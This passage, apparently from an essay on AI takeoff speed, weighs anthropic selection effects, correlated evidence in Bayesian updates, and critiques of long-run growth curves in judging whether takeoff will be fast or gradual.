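Some events were certain to appear in any history that someone is around to read. The most important example, which Shulman and Bostrom studied in 2012, is the evolution of intelligence. Every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved in its own past, whether this happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion. Finding it in our past therefore doesn't show whether evolution produces intelligence easily or only by extraordinary luck. Some philosophers think our existence favours theories on which more observers exist, and so favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but others reject this reasoning.

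This selection effect weakens the argument that general intelligence must be easy to build because evolution managed it. It also bears on the dispute between Mowshowitz and Pope over whether the human advance is evidence for a sharp left turn. Only a species that has pulled far ahead of other animals can discuss AI, so we were bound to find some advance in our past, but not necessarily a sudden one. A species could have reached the same point over 50 million years. We should therefore ask how likely the advance was to be sudden, given that it happened.

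The date of a single evolutionary breakthrough shows little about how hard it was. Suppose a lineage has a billion years to make one lucky step that takes ten billion years on average. Most lineages fail, and those that succeed do so, on average, about halfway through the billion years. If the step takes a trillion years on average, far fewer lineages succeed, but their average success date is still about halfway through.

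Several breakthroughs close together are more informative than one. If a lineage needed two independent steps of this kind and made both, the chance that they fell within two million years of each other is about 0.4%. So the steady growth of hominid brains over the last two million years was probably not a series of flukes, though a single fluke could have started it. The selection effect therefore leaves Yudkowsky's argument about returns on cognition mostly intact.

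Such a fluke wouldn't clearly favour gradual takeoff, because AI developers might also find its equivalent late.

The selection effect doesn't apply to animals outside our lineage, since we would exist whether or not ravens were clever. It also doesn't apply to the records of ships, explosives or AI benchmarks. It applies partly to world output. Only people in an advanced economy build computers and worry about AI, so they were likely to find at least one great acceleration in their past. But nothing guaranteed how large or abrupt it would be, or that another would follow.

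### Adding up the evidence

Suppose someone gives fast takeoff a 30% chance, as Christiano once did, and then learns of a trend that is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast. The odds rise from 30:70 to 60:70, or 46%. Three such trends, treated as independent, multiply the original odds by eight and raise the probability to 77%.

But few of these trends are independent. Hanson and Roodman describe much the same economic history, brains and culture grew in the same lineage, and METR and Epoch AI test many of the same models. To see how much this matters, suppose each of three trends has a 60% chance of appearing if takeoff will be fast and a 30% chance if it will be gradual. Suppose also that all three might have a single cause, in which case they appear or fail to appear together.

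| Chance that the three trends share one cause | Combined effect on the odds | Probability of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 times | 77% |
| 10% | 4.7 times | 67% |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 52% |
| 100% | 2 times | 46% |

Even a 10% chance that the trends share a cause lowers the estimate by ten percentage points. If takeoff will be gradual, all three trends would appear only 2.7% of the time if they were independent, but 30% of the time if they had a single cause. Someone who expects gradual takeoff and sees all three can therefore reasonably suspect a common cause.

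A historical trend is even weaker evidence if the same process may not govern AI. If there is a one in four chance that it does, a single trend raises a probability of 30% to only about 34%.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence for gradual takeoff. One trend that is twice as likely if takeoff will be gradual lowers 30% to 18%, and three independent ones lower it to 5%. So a person could get from 30% to either 77% or 5% by choosing which three trends to count.

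It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Christiano already knew about human evolution and economic history when he gave his 30%, so he shouldn't adjust it for them again. AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures need adjusting before use in a calculation like this. Nobody has measured how much more likely any of these trends is on one view than on the other, so the factor of two is a judgement, and people who disagree about AI will often disagree about that too.

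### Objections to long-run curves

Some critics think people read far too much into curves fitted to long-run data. Fisher and Severini (2025), writing as political scientists in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. Their oldest example of a failed curve is from the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general law of accelerating technology, which he later applied to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

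Critics of exponential forecasts have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he called the forecast notional. Fisher and Severini put US internet use at about 92% and still rising.

Modis has a long-running dispute with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that single technologies follow S-curves but thinks a series of them produces exponential growth overall. Data from the early part of a curve can hardly settle this. Until a quantity on a standard S-curve reaches a tenth of its eventual maximum, it grows at least 90% as fast as it would if its growth were exponential.

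Fisher and Severini object to the method both sides use. An S-curve makes sense for the share of people who use the internet, because that share has a natural maximum. But wars, institutions and unforeseen inventions also shape technology as a whole, and fitting a single curve to all of history assumes that their combined effect will continue to follow it. They conclude that anyone who expects human-level AI soon has to defend the claims that machines can be intelligent, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

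This is a strong criticism of Kurzweil, who extends his curve back to the Big Bang. It is weaker against Erdil and Besiroglu, whose case for explosive growth depends on whether AI can replace workers rather than on whether history has followed one law. It also applies more to the date of human-level AI than to takeoff speed. Even if technology stopped growing exponentially for 50 years, AI could still advance very quickly once it reached human level.

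Someone who rejects every precedent can still predict a takeoff lasting hours or decades, but the prediction then depends on a theory that nobody has tested on any past case. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had never thought of checking his theory against past growth rates until Hanson suggested it. People who decline to make any forecast usually still plan as if the next few decades will resemble the last few, which is itself an extrapolation from the past.

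The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his forecasts of AI's economic effects to ten years. This avoids some speculation about the long run, but an entire takeoff could happen in that time. Fisher and Severini blame universities for dismissing the long run as a subject, and want philosophers of history and political theorists to take part in the debate.

### Where the records agree and clash

Human abilities, world output and AI capabilities have all grown faster in some periods than in earlier ones. In most of these records, broad totals change more smoothly than their parts. For example, the arrival of nuclear weapons didn't stand out in world output, and the leap on ARC-AGI-1 barely showed in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

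Human evolution and the history of technology give conflicting evidence about what happens when a system becomes much more general. Humans gained a huge range of abilities in a short time by evolutionary standards. By contrast, heavily funded technologies have rarely made large jumps in performance or value, and no recent advance in AI seems to have produced a large share of the tested skills at once. Christiano's argument about changing selection pressures can explain both patterns, but so can Yudkowsky's view that AI developers haven't yet found the kind of change that made humans so general.

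The economic records also conflict. Hanson's growth modes imply that the next acceleration could be abrupt, while Roodman's curve implies that growth in 2019 should have been about twice as fast as it was. Research across the American economy has shown steeply diminishing returns, but several estimates of the returns to AI software research are high enough to sustain an explosion.

How much weight to give human evolution or past technologies depends partly on what AI developers are selecting for, a question Ngo raises. Past technologies are the closer comparison if developers directly improve AI's ability to handle unfamiliar work, and human evolution is closer if they mainly improve scores on tasks that are easy to check.
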